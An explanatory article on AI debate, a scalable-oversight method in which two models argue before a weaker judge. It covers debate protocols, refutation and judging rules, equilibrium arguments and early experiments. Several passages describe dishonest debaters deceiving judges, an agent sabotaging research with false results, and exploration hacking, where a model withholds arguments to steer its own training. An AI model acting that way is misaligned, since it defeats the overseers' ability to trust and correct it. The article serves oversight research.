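# Conclusive refutations and revisable judgements in AI debate

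## How AI debate works and what "conclusive" can mean

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about an answer before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides who wins, and developers use these decisions to train the debaters to argue more like past winners. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can give accurate feedback to AI systems more capable than themselves.

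Researchers have since written many debate protocols, or sets of rules. Every protocol needs a verdict, the judge's final decision, which determines what each debater gains or loses. Protocols differ in what a debater must show before the judge gives a verdict. Some require an objection so narrow and easy to check that any careful judge would have to accept it. Others let the judge rule on arguments that are not conclusive on their own, change the ruling as replies come in, or answer with a probability.

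### Why people cannot simply grade the answers

Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This works when the scorer can recognise a good answer. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. A person could not steer the robot through the backflip but can easily judge it by watching. The method stops working when the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after hearing an explanation. A second system could point out flaws in the answer, but its criticisms can also be flawed, so the person may be unable to judge those either.

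In *Writeup*, their account of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to a layperson who hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist has little reason to be careful and so tends to give lazy or incorrect answers. They also cite a machine learning agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional clip shown to human evaluators.

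More recent work addresses larger tasks. The motivating example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences, which even an expert would struggle to grade directly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an agent inside an AI company that does research tasks that would take 5 to 15 days of human labour and might sabotage them by reporting false results.

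Debate helps the judge by adding a second debater, which is about as capable as the first and gains if the first one's answer fails, so it has an incentive to look for mistakes. The judge then assesses their dispute, which may be much easier than assessing the answer. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, compares the debaters to expert witnesses who argue before a jury.

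### The rules of play

In Irving and colleagues' version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

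Many experiments assign the sides instead. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a set-up in which the judge faces a question with two possible answers and each debater must argue for a different one, so one debater always has the wrong side. An honest debater makes only claims it believes true and objects only to claims it believes false. When sides are assigned and both debaters know the answer, at most one of them is honest, whereas both may be honest when they choose their own sides.

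The order of speaking also matters, since debaters who take turns may gain from going first or last. Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest debater could frame the problem misleadingly, so that the honest debater used up their space attacking the framing instead of making a constructive case. They therefore had both sides write their arguments at the same time, then their objections. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements too, or holding two debates on each question with the order reversed.

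One debater gains exactly what the other loses. If both could earn a reward for seeming honest, they could cooperate on statements that sound consistent but are all false. The size of the rewards can depend on the judge's stated confidence, as it does for Bowman's debaters. If the judge is 75 per cent sure of one answer, the debater defending it receives a small gain and the opponent a small loss.

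*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a current training run at Google DeepMind. One debater, the solver, writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the other, the critic, writes a critique. In a longer version, the solver also writes a rebuttal. A weaker model that stays fixed during training then votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct. If a share *r* of the votes favours the solution, the solver receives a reward of *r* and the critic receives 1 − *r*, so six favourable votes out of eight give 0.75 and 0.25. A critic that honestly confirms a correct solution therefore earns little.

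Both debaters in that experiment are the same model with different prompts, so training it in either role changes the weights it uses in both. This is called self-play, because the system improves by playing against itself, and it earlier produced very strong programs for Go and chess. Each improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate, so the verdicts matter mainly for training.

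Researchers test whether the second debater adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer and is rewarded only if the judge picks it. The judge can question the consultant, but no opponent points out what the consultant has left out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds a simpler comparison, in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer.

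### Narrowing the dispute

A short exchange cannot cover everything that bears on a hard question, so most protocols use decomposition, which splits a claim into subclaims that together imply or support it. Suppose an AI system claims that a payroll program pays every employee correctly. It might support this by claiming that the program reads the time sheets correctly, applies the right overtime rate and deducts the right tax. If the opponent disputes only the overtime rate, the debate can continue on that subclaim alone. This step is called recursion, and the debaters can repeat it until the dispute is small enough for the judge to decide.

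Barnes and colleagues turned to explicit recursion after dishonest debaters in free-form debates ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. Under the new rules, a debater who faces an objection must concede it or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until nobody challenges an objection or the debate reaches a depth limit. The judge then decides the final round, whose winner wins the whole debate.

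*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a simpler protocol from earlier theoretical work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One debater reports a long computation step by step, and the opponent may interrupt at any step to say that the report is wrong. The judge then checks only that step. If the opponent never objects, the reporting debater wins.

In both protocols the judge looks at a tiny part of the case and rules on all of it. The verdict on the whole case therefore depends heavily on the ruling on the overtime rate, so it matters in what sense that ruling is final.

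### Settling a claim, reopening a ruling, changing a mind

People describe arguments, rulings and judges' opinions as "conclusive", and any one of these can be conclusive without the others. A refutation is conclusive if the argument itself settles the disputed claim, a ruling is conclusive if the rules don't allow anyone to reopen it, and a judge's opinion is conclusive if the judge is unwilling to reconsider it.

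Suppose the dispute over the payroll program has narrowed to the claim that it pays the overtime rate for every hour above forty. The opponent says that if the judge enters 41 hours, the program will pay all of them at the ordinary rate. The judge enters 41 hours and sees that the opponent is right. This is a conclusive refutation, an objection that rests on a point the judge can check alone and that settles the disputed claim. One counterexample is enough here because the claim was about every hour above forty.

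If the opponent instead says that somebody changed the overtime code last week and wrote no test for it, the refutation is inconclusive. It gives the judge a reason, perhaps a good one, to be less confident, but the program may still be correct.

The rules can treat the two objections alike. If they end the debate at this point, the judge might rule against the program because of the missing test, and that ruling would be as final as one based on the failed run. If the program is in fact correct, its defender has lost with a true claim, and training will discourage the claim. If the rules allow a reply, the defender can show that last week's change only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment. The judge's earlier ruling was then a provisional judgement, a decision made during the debate that a later argument may overturn. The rules may also allow a reply to the failed run. No honest reply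 will save the claim, but a dishonest debater could use the extra turn to confuse the judge.

The judge's opinion need not follow either the argument or the rules. A judge who ruled against the program may read the code the next day, after the payoffs are fixed, and decide that it was fine. Another judge, who trusts the program, may see the wrong amount for 41 hours and dismiss it as a typing error, so even a conclusive refutation can fail to convince the person giving the verdict. Irving and colleagues count this second kind of failure among the main worries about debate, as a form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion.

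Actual protocols combine these properties in different ways. Holland and colleagues' protocol lets the judge make one check, and the result is final. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, by contrast, is an essay that proposes a different scoring system, in which the judge rules after every turn. Each ruling assumes that no later argument will defeat the latest one, but the next turn may overturn it. Payoffs add up turn by turn, so the whole series of rulings determines them, and a debater keeps the points from a ruling even if a later turn overturns it.

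Rules can also reopen a debate for reasons that have little to do with refutation. Barnes and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to question an earlier copy of their opponent, one that could not adjust its answers to what had happened since. Human debaters cannot be copied, so substitutes were needed. Under one of them, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can send the debate back to the round that the question was about. The opponent commits to an answer there, and the debate continues from that point. This reopens everything after that round, even though nobody has shown any claim to be false.

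Bowman instead puts the burden on the judge, who should commit to an answer with high confidence only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for it, and may stay at 50–50 even when one debater has clearly argued better. The aim is to make the answers the judge does reach reliable, though this leaves many debates undecided.

In the design by Irving and colleagues, a debate ideally ends when the losing side believes that nothing further would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the next statement may raise something the judge had not considered. The judge's openness is therefore useful during the debate, but if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side when the turns run out, the method is not working. Experimenters can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion along the way. Whether judges change their minds for the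 better is an empirical question, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports different results for people and for models.

### Why one debate proves little

Proponents of debate can accept that a liar will sometimes win, because their argument concerns the strategies that debaters end up with after a great deal of training. It relies on the idea of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing only its own strategy. Buhl and colleagues stress that these strategies are whole policies, meaning the trained models' ways of playing every debate, and that the gain is an average over all debates. A lie that works once does not undermine an honest equilibrium if the habit of telling such lies loses more often than it wins.

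Barnes and colleagues state that honesty would be the best policy if the judge preferred the honest debater more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. The argument assumes that the two roles are symmetric and that one debater must win. At any equilibrium, each debater then wins half the time, because a debater who did worse could copy the other's strategy. If one debater were using a dishonest strategy, the opponent could switch to honesty and win more than half the time, so the pair of strategies would not be an equilibrium.

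This condition is weaker than it may sound. A judge who sides with the honest debater 55 per cent of the time, whatever lie the other debater tells, would push training in the right direction and still get 45 per cent of debates wrong. Random mistakes matter less than mistakes that a debater can learn to produce. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training and worry about systematic ones, such as those that come from exploiting people's biases. In practice, Barnes and colleagues set a much stricter target. They wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes, so that the honest debater's advantage could not be mistaken for luck.

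The debaters also have to be evenly matched. If one is much stronger, it may lie in ways that the other cannot refute, so its victories are weak evidence that it was right. Using the same model on both sides removes most of this problem, but the two roles still require different skills. One debater has to write a correct solution and the other has to find errors in it, and one of these skills may be easier to learn.

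Even if an honest equilibrium exists, training may not find it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2018 that self-play had no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a failure in which both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. The first debater to start lying again then wins. A capable model might also avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, a problem known as exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues consider the lack of reliable safeguards against it a major gap in their own case for debate. Even if training succeeds, they claim only that it reaches an approximate equilibrium, with an error rate below some bound.

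A single transcript is therefore weak evidence about a protocol, whether the honest or the dishonest side wins. A dishonest strategy that keeps winning after capable opponents have trained against it would be far stronger evidence against the protocol.

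## Refutations that end in a point the judge can check

In the protocol Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the debaters narrow their dispute until a conclusive refutation can end it. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate began as a variant of Christiano's work on breaking complex questions into easier ones that a language model could answer honestly. In debate, the opponent chooses which part of the question to examine.

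The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They do not prove this, and they say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. The intuition is that a lie about a large question has to fit many facts, so a single fact that it does not fit is enough to refute it. They hope that, if the claim is true, debaters at equilibrium will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, training can get close to this equilibrium, and the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without debate.

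### A holiday, and a rule against changing one's mind

In the main example, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns.

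The debate about whether to visit Alaska or Bali leaves out most of what a traveller might want to know, such as that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer. Irving and colleagues picture every possible point, reply and counter-reply as a huge tree. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which is too big to show to anyone, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters are strong and one runs out of replies on that path, this is evidence that there were no better replies elsewhere. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go cannot tell whether an expert's opening move was good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two experts.

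Suppose that Alice, instead of bringing up the passport, says, "Wait, no... Hawaii!" Hawaii is warm, and an American doesn't need a passport to go there, so it may be the best answer yet. Alice still loses under the rules, because her answer was Alaska and Bali was enough to refute it.

People would find it harsh to make someone lose for switching to a better answer. Irving and colleagues accept this because they care about how debaters behave after training, when each should be using the best arguments available. If Alice could switch without penalty, she could open with a careless answer and improve it only when Bob objected. Because switching loses the debate, she does better to open with Hawaii. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two turns are enough to reward the best one, since Bob can beat any other answer by naming a better place. Bob's victory in a single debate shows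 only that Alaska was not the best choice, since there may be somewhere better than Bali.

Under another of their rules, a debater loses if the opponent refutes even one argument. Bob can therefore ignore nine of Alice's ten arguments and win by refuting the tenth, whereas judges in competitive debating between people penalise a team that leaves an opposing argument unanswered. If Bob had to answer all ten, the debate would spread over many branches of the tree and could no longer be short. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges will find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

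### Adding up eight numbers

A small sum shows how the narrowing works. The list 3, 9, 4, 7, 6, 2, 8, 5 adds up to 44, but Alice claims the total is 47. The judge can add two numbers but has no time to add eight. The rules require Alice to support each disputed total by splitting the list in half and giving a total for each half. Bob then chooses which half to dispute.

| Claim that Bob disputes | How Alice supports it | What the judge verifies |
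|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers make 47 | The first four make 23 and the last four make 24 | 23 + 24 = 47 |
| 6, 2, 8 and 5 make 24 | 6 and 2 make 8, and 8 and 5 make 16 | 8 + 16 = 24 |
| 8 and 5 make 16 | There is nothing left to split | 8 + 5 = 13, so the claim is false |

The judge does one addition at each step, three in all, whereas adding up the whole list would take seven. Each time the list doubles in length, the judge does only one more addition. For a list of about a million numbers, the judge would do 20 additions instead of about a million.

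Alice cannot avoid refutation by splitting the list differently. Her total of 47 is three too high, so if her two halves add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong. She can put the whole error in one half, as she does here, or spread it over both by claiming 24 and 23, which gives Bob two false claims to choose from. If she gives the true halves, 23 and 21, the judge sees that they make 44. Bob cannot refute Alice if she is honest. If she claims 44 and he disputes the second half and then the last pair, the debate ends with the judge confirming that 8 and 5 make 13.

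The final check covers only part of the sum. The judge accepts that the first four numbers make 23 and that 6 and 2 make 8 only because Bob did not dispute them. The check shows that Alice's working is wrong, but it does not show that her total is wrong. If she had claimed the correct total of 44 but supported it with 22 and 22, Bob could have defeated her in the same way. To be safe, a debater therefore needs both a correct answer and correct support for it.

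Alice could also write out all her working at the start. She might give the running totals 3, 12, 16, 23, 29, 31, 42 and 47, and Bob would point to 42. The judge would add 8 to 31, get 39, and rule against Alice. The judge has less to check this way, although Alice has to write more. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little a judge needs to read under this kind of rule. They treat a calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which turns two bits (zeros or ones) into one. One debater writes down every gate's output, and the other points to a wrong one. For a circuit of *s* gates, the judge reads about log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate is disputed and three more bits (its claimed output and its two inputs) to check it.

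The researchers estimate that for an input of a million bits, the judge would need to read only about 20. The judge could not read far fewer, because any answer that depends on all *n* bits of the input requires reading at least log₂ *n* of them. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers list as an open question whether debates between real language models would require nearly as little reading.

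### How far a limited judge can reach

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to ask how hard a question could be and still, in principle, be settled by debate. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. The debaters can use unlimited computation.

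The questions that the judge can answer without debaters form a class called P. If one debater may make a single statement, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check once someone has found them. This larger class is called NP. Suppose the question is whether 200 wedding guests can sit at 20 tables with no two enemies together. Finding a seating plan may take a very long time, but checking one is easy, so a debater can settle the question by producing a plan that works.

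A single statement does not help as much if the question is whether a given plan is the cheapest one. The judge can check what it costs but cannot rule out a cheaper plan that nobody has mentioned. If a second debater may reply, that debater can produce the cheaper plan, and if even a perfect opponent cannot find one, the first debater is right. In general, the first debater wins a two-turn debate if some statement *x* convinces the judge whatever reply *y* the opponent gives. Questions of this form belong to the second level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, and each further turn adds a level:

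∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Here *q* is the question, *H* is the judge, and 1 means that the judge sides with the first debater. ∃ ("there is a statement") marks the first debater's turns, and ∀ ("for every statement") marks the opponent's. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Theorists widely believe that it is far larger than NP, but nobody has proved this.

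Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, there are more than 10³⁰ numbers to go through. In a debate, Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and in its lower half, which also fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 100 rounds one number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime, and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

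They present this as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. Their theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake. In the general case, an honest debater may also need an exponential amount of computation, which no real system can perform.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this last requirement for a narrower class of problems. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a little more computation than solving the problem directly would take, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. If human judgements are consistent, the judge needs the same number of them however long the reasoning is. However, the protocols only work for reasoning that people could check in full by reading every step.

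### The 2018 image experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They had trained the judge, a neural network, to recognise a digit from six bright pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time.

The two debaters saw the whole image. Each named a digit, one true and one false, and they took turns revealing bright pixels until the judge had seen six. The judge chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not fake them. A search program, not a trained model, chose each debater's moves after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge, so both sides played close to their best.

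The honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images. With only four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2 per cent when the pixels were chosen at random, and the honest debater won 85.2 per cent of the time. The scoring favoured the liar, because the researchers ran the game with each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

The liar had to name a digit in advance, and this commitment mattered a great deal. In a version without it, the liar won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit, and the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Like the rule against switching to Hawaii, the commitment stopped the liar from changing its story in response to the other side's moves.

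Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. A dark pixel at a point where every 8 is bright would prove that the digit was not an 8, but the rules did not let the honest debater show one. No single pixel settled the matter, so the judge had to weigh all six together. The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage, but it does not test whether debaters can narrow a dispute to one checkable point.

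An informal game with people came closer to testing that. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal only one pixel. Alice, the honest player, says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument continues until they disagree about one pixel, which Alice reveals. The researchers found that the honest player usually won, but they published no figures.

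Debate is meant for advanced systems that would have to reason better than the judge, but in both games the debaters only had to have seen something the judge had not. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* describes later tests in which the debaters' advantage was in reasoning, using GPT-4o and other language models that have all since been superseded. Debate did not consistently do better than a judge without debaters. Earlier work had found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges when the debaters had more information, but this relationship did not hold in these tests.

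### When the question calls for judgement

The sum of eight numbers is an easy case. The judge can add 8 and 5 reliably, the totals of the two halves determine the total of the list, and Bob can find the error by doing the sum himself. A conclusive refutation needs a judge who is reliable at the last step, a valid decomposition and an opponent able to find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe a task where each of these is harder to get. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice does a meta-analysis, which combines the results of existing studies. She must search the literature, exclude any study with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Bob may object to any step.

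Suppose Bob objects when Alice excludes one of the studies. The judge then has to decide whether the study has a clear methodological flaw, and sensible people may disagree about that. The protocol therefore has Alice state the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say three quarters. After Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to her estimate.

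This ends the debate on a point that anyone can check by counting votes. But the vote measures how raters respond to the study, which may differ from whether the study is flawed. If most raters overlook a subtle error, a debater who predicts their mistake will beat one who is right about the study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when humans misjudge some of the questions that reach them.

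Mathematical refutations are easier to check, because a judge can sometimes check a step without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference, and a judge who knows none of the technical terms may still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. Alice cannot then move on to another step, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues still expect readers to feel uneasy about whether people can reliably check statements full of words they do not know. "Clear methodological flaw" is harder to apply, because the judge must know something about research methods.

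A correct ruling on the study may also fail to settle the question about caffeine. In the sum, an error of three in the last pair made the total wrong by three, but leaving one relevant study out of a meta-analysis of forty may make almost no difference to the result. If a single flaw is enough to lose the debate, Alice loses anyway, even though her conclusion may be right. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. One debater could also summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works in general.

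Conversely, every step can pass inspection even though the conclusion is wrong. Irving and colleagues noticed this in debates about simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose "random" events that each looked plausible but together led to an outcome that would almost never occur. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by combining random numbers from both debaters at every step, so that neither debater controls the result. Their guarantee also requires that small shifts in human judgement at individual steps cannot add up to a large change in the final answer.

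Finally, Bob has to find the mistake. For the sum, he only needs to redo the arithmetic. For the meta-analysis, he has to read the studies and predict how human raters would see each of them. The 2023 theory assumes that both debaters can do this very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the debaters' abilities. If Bob can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is wrong, he can't show the judge a specific mistake, and a false argument can win.

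Irving and colleagues do not expect debate to settle every question. They want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank confidently, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Judges would have to be strict about accepting such arguments, because debate would be useless if a debater could always win by saying that nobody knows.

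In a later protocol, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the judge evaluates the entire argument, without a tree of subclaims or a single point that must decide the verdict. The Anthropic researchers expect this to make debate less brittle, but they also expect that some questions will take an extreme amount of effort to resolve and that others may become impossible to resolve.

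## What a judge may infer from a claim nobody refuted

In the debate over the sum of eight numbers, the judge accepts that the first four add up to 23 without checking. Bob was looking for an error and didn't challenge that claim, so the judge treats his silence as evidence that it is true. Any short debate about a large question depends on such evidence, because the debaters can test only a few of the claims they make. How strong the evidence is depends on whether Bob could have exposed a false claim in the time he had, and whether he would have gained by doing so.

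Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to reward whoever said the most useful true thing, but that instruction gives no guidance on what to infer from a claim nobody refuted. Abram Demski raised the problem in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), posted on the AI Alignment Forum. He wanted instructions that would make honesty the best strategy at equilibrium and reward improvement before the debaters reached it. A human judge would have to be able to follow them both early in training, when the debaters argue badly, and late, when they argue well. His test case was a judge who can add only two numbers but has to teach the debaters to add a long list.

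### Demski's candidate rules

Demski thinks debaters would learn little if the judge sided with whoever seemed more likely to be right. Suppose both debaters are still poor at arguing, and Bob catches Alice in an error about half of the list. An honest judge learns that Alice's working is wrong but has little more reason to believe Bob's total, so Bob may gain nothing from a good objection. Demski compares this to a school debate judge who votes for the position they believe, and so ignores any argument that doesn't change their mind, however good it is.

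Splitting the list does not help early in training either. The judge is supposed to believe Alice's totals for the two halves because Bob would expose a false one. Until Bob can do this reliably, the totals are two more numbers the judge cannot check.

The rule may still fail once the debaters are good. A judge who distrusts them has only unverified totals and a few sums of two numbers, which isn't enough to work out the full total. If the judge trusts them, a different problem arises in the version Demski had in mind, where Alice answers first and can pick the correct answer, leaving Bob to defend something else. After enough training, the judge expects Alice to be right and Bob's objections to be lies. Even if Bob catches her in a false statement, the judge may assume it was a slip that didn't affect her total, so Alice has little reason to stay honest. Demski allowed that a moderately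 trusting judge might avoid both problems, but he wanted to see an argument for it.

Demski also considered a rule from school debating, under which a claim counts as correct if nobody opposes it and as wrong if somebody refutes it, unless a further argument refutes the refutation. This gives debaters a reason to answer each other from the start of training, but he quickly dismissed it because it rewards whoever speaks last. Suppose Alice claims that the eight numbers add up to 47, and Bob replies that the last four add up to only 21. If Alice has the last turn, she can say that they add up to 24. Her reply is false, but she wins because nobody has refuted it and the judge cannot add four numbers. With more training, debaters would get better at saving such claims for the end.

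Another possibility is that the first debater to state a falsehood loses. Demski took this rule from the example in which Alice loses for switching her answer from Alaska to Hawaii. A falsehood is anything the judge believes to be wrong, perhaps after hearing the opponent's arguments. If nobody states one, the judge gives an honest opinion. Demski first expected debaters to stay honest for longer and longer under this rule, since every lie would give the opponent a chance to win.

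He changed his mind because the judge no longer assumes that unrefuted claims are correct. In his imaginary debate, one AI system says that a list adds up to 92 and refuses to explain. Its opponent says 91 and supports this with totals of 50 and 41 for the two halves. The judge can check that 50 and 41 make 91 but has no time to check either half. The first system calls its opponent a liar and wins, because the judge has learned that whoever answers first is usually right. The opponent gains nothing by splitting the list, and each extra total is another statement the judge might think false. The rule may discourage blatant lies early in training, but debaters who have learned to avoid those do best by saying as little as possible.

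### Counting the steps that remain

Christiano replied to Demski the next day with a rule that depends on how many steps of the debate remain. If no steps remain, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said and infers nothing from the lack of objections. If *N* + 1 steps remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement it made in a debate of *N* steps.

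The list of numbers shows why it matters how many steps are left. Suppose that in each step, a debater splits a total in two and the opponent picks a half to dispute. The judge can add two numbers, so a claim about a pair needs no steps. Exposing a false claim about four numbers takes one step, and exposing one about eight takes two. If, with one step left, Alice says that four numbers add up to 24 and Bob doesn't object, she is probably right, because he could have forced her to make a false claim about a pair if she were wrong. If no steps are left, his silence is not evidence for her claim. The same is true if she makes a claim about eight numbers with one step left, because his challenge would end at four numbers, which the judge cannot add.

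Once the lack of a refutation is good evidence about four numbers with one step left, it is also good evidence about eight with two steps left and about sixteen with three. Christiano hoped that longer debates would let judges draw stronger and stronger conclusions in this way. He considered it an open research question what a judge should conclude about questions less tidy than sums when two conflicting answers could both survive *N* steps.

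He also said that the assumption would be false early in training, when a debater may miss an error that it had plenty of time to expose. Even for debaters late in training, he would claim only that neither expects to win by a significant margin in a debate of *N* steps. Silence from a skilled opponent therefore means that the opponent did not expect to gain by challenging the claim, which is weaker than admitting that the claim is true.

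Demski asked why debaters would bother to justify anything under this rule. Christiano answered that a debater who gives a justification beats one who gives none, unless the opponent challenges it. A false justification may work for a while, but the opponent will eventually learn to challenge it. In practice, his team told judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. An argument did not help a debater if the opposite claim would have seemed just as reasonable, but it usually helped if it was simple enough to support conclusively in the remaining steps. In Demski's imaginary debate, the system that offered 50 and 41 would now beat the one that refused to explain, if enough steps remained to test the two halves.

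Demski still worried about circular arguments with loops longer than the debate, and about chains of argument so deep that the debaters would run out of steps before reaching the flaw. Christiano replied that a judge with no steps left should accept "X because Y and Z" only if Y, Z and the inference are all self-evident. Otherwise "I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X". A debate over a circular argument ends at claims the judge is very unsure about, and this uncertainty carries back to the conclusion. Under this rule, a true claim also remains only a suspicion if its supporting argument is too long for the debate.

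### Known and random endings

Christiano's rule works only if everyone knows how many steps remain. Demski objected that debaters could exploit this knowledge by saving indefensible statements for the last turn, when nobody can criticise them, and using the turn before that for statements that take more than one step to refute. He suggested ending debates at random, with the same chance of stopping after every step. Each statement would then face the same expected scrutiny, regardless of when a debater made it.

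Christiano replied that debate would not work that way. He did not explain why, but one possible reason is that debates would often end before a long refutation was finished. If a debate has a one-in-four chance of stopping after each step, a false claim that takes one step to refute survives a quarter of the time. One that takes ten steps survives about 94 per cent of the time, because only about 6 per cent of debates last another ten steps. A liar could therefore make claims that take many steps to refute at any point with little risk, and the judge could infer almost nothing when nobody refuted them.

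When a debate is known to last ten steps, the opponent has time to expose a deep lie told at the start. Lies told near the end still go unanswered, but they do little harm if the judge gives no credit to statements made too late for a reply. Christiano's rule therefore depends on whether people can actually ignore a persuasive closing statement.

### Kosoy's defence of honest opinion

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher who answered Demski, thought judges should state their honest opinion. She accepted that wins and losses alone would give the debaters too little to learn from at first, but thought developers could supply other data, either by first training the system on debates between people or by letting it observe people for a long time. A system that has learned to predict human behaviour in general can also predict a judge's rulings.

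She had also been picturing a different game, with yes-or-no questions and assigned sides, so that the judge has no reason to trust either debater before the debate starts. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his objections. But with assigned sides, one can only ask whether a long enough debate usually exposes the false side. Demski's other reservation about binary questions was that the most useful answer is often "it depends" or "both are wrong". Forcing a choice may turn the debate into an argument about what the question means.

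For questions that allow any answer, Kosoy suggested basing the payoffs on probabilities reported by the judge, *p*₁ that the first debater's answer is correct and *p*₂ that the second debater's is. The first debater receives *p*₁ − *p*₂ and the second receives *p*₂ − *p*₁. If the judge reports 0.8 and 0.3, the payoffs are 0.5 and −0.5. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, since both answers may be right or both wrong. If the debaters give the same answer, each receives zero. Kosoy expected both to answer honestly at equilibrium.

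Demski replied that debaters who give the same answer learn nothing from the debate. They could start agreeing long before their answers are any good, because both are the same neural network. If the first debater wins ties instead, the second does best by choosing a plausible lie, and the judge again learns to trust whoever answers first. Kosoy pointed out that zero is not the best possible payoff, so a learning algorithm still has an incentive to explore other answers. Rohin Shah, another participant, thought that standard methods would be enough, such as a bonus for varied answers that developers phase out during training. Kosoy conceded that debaters who agree have no incentive to look for flaws in each other's answers.

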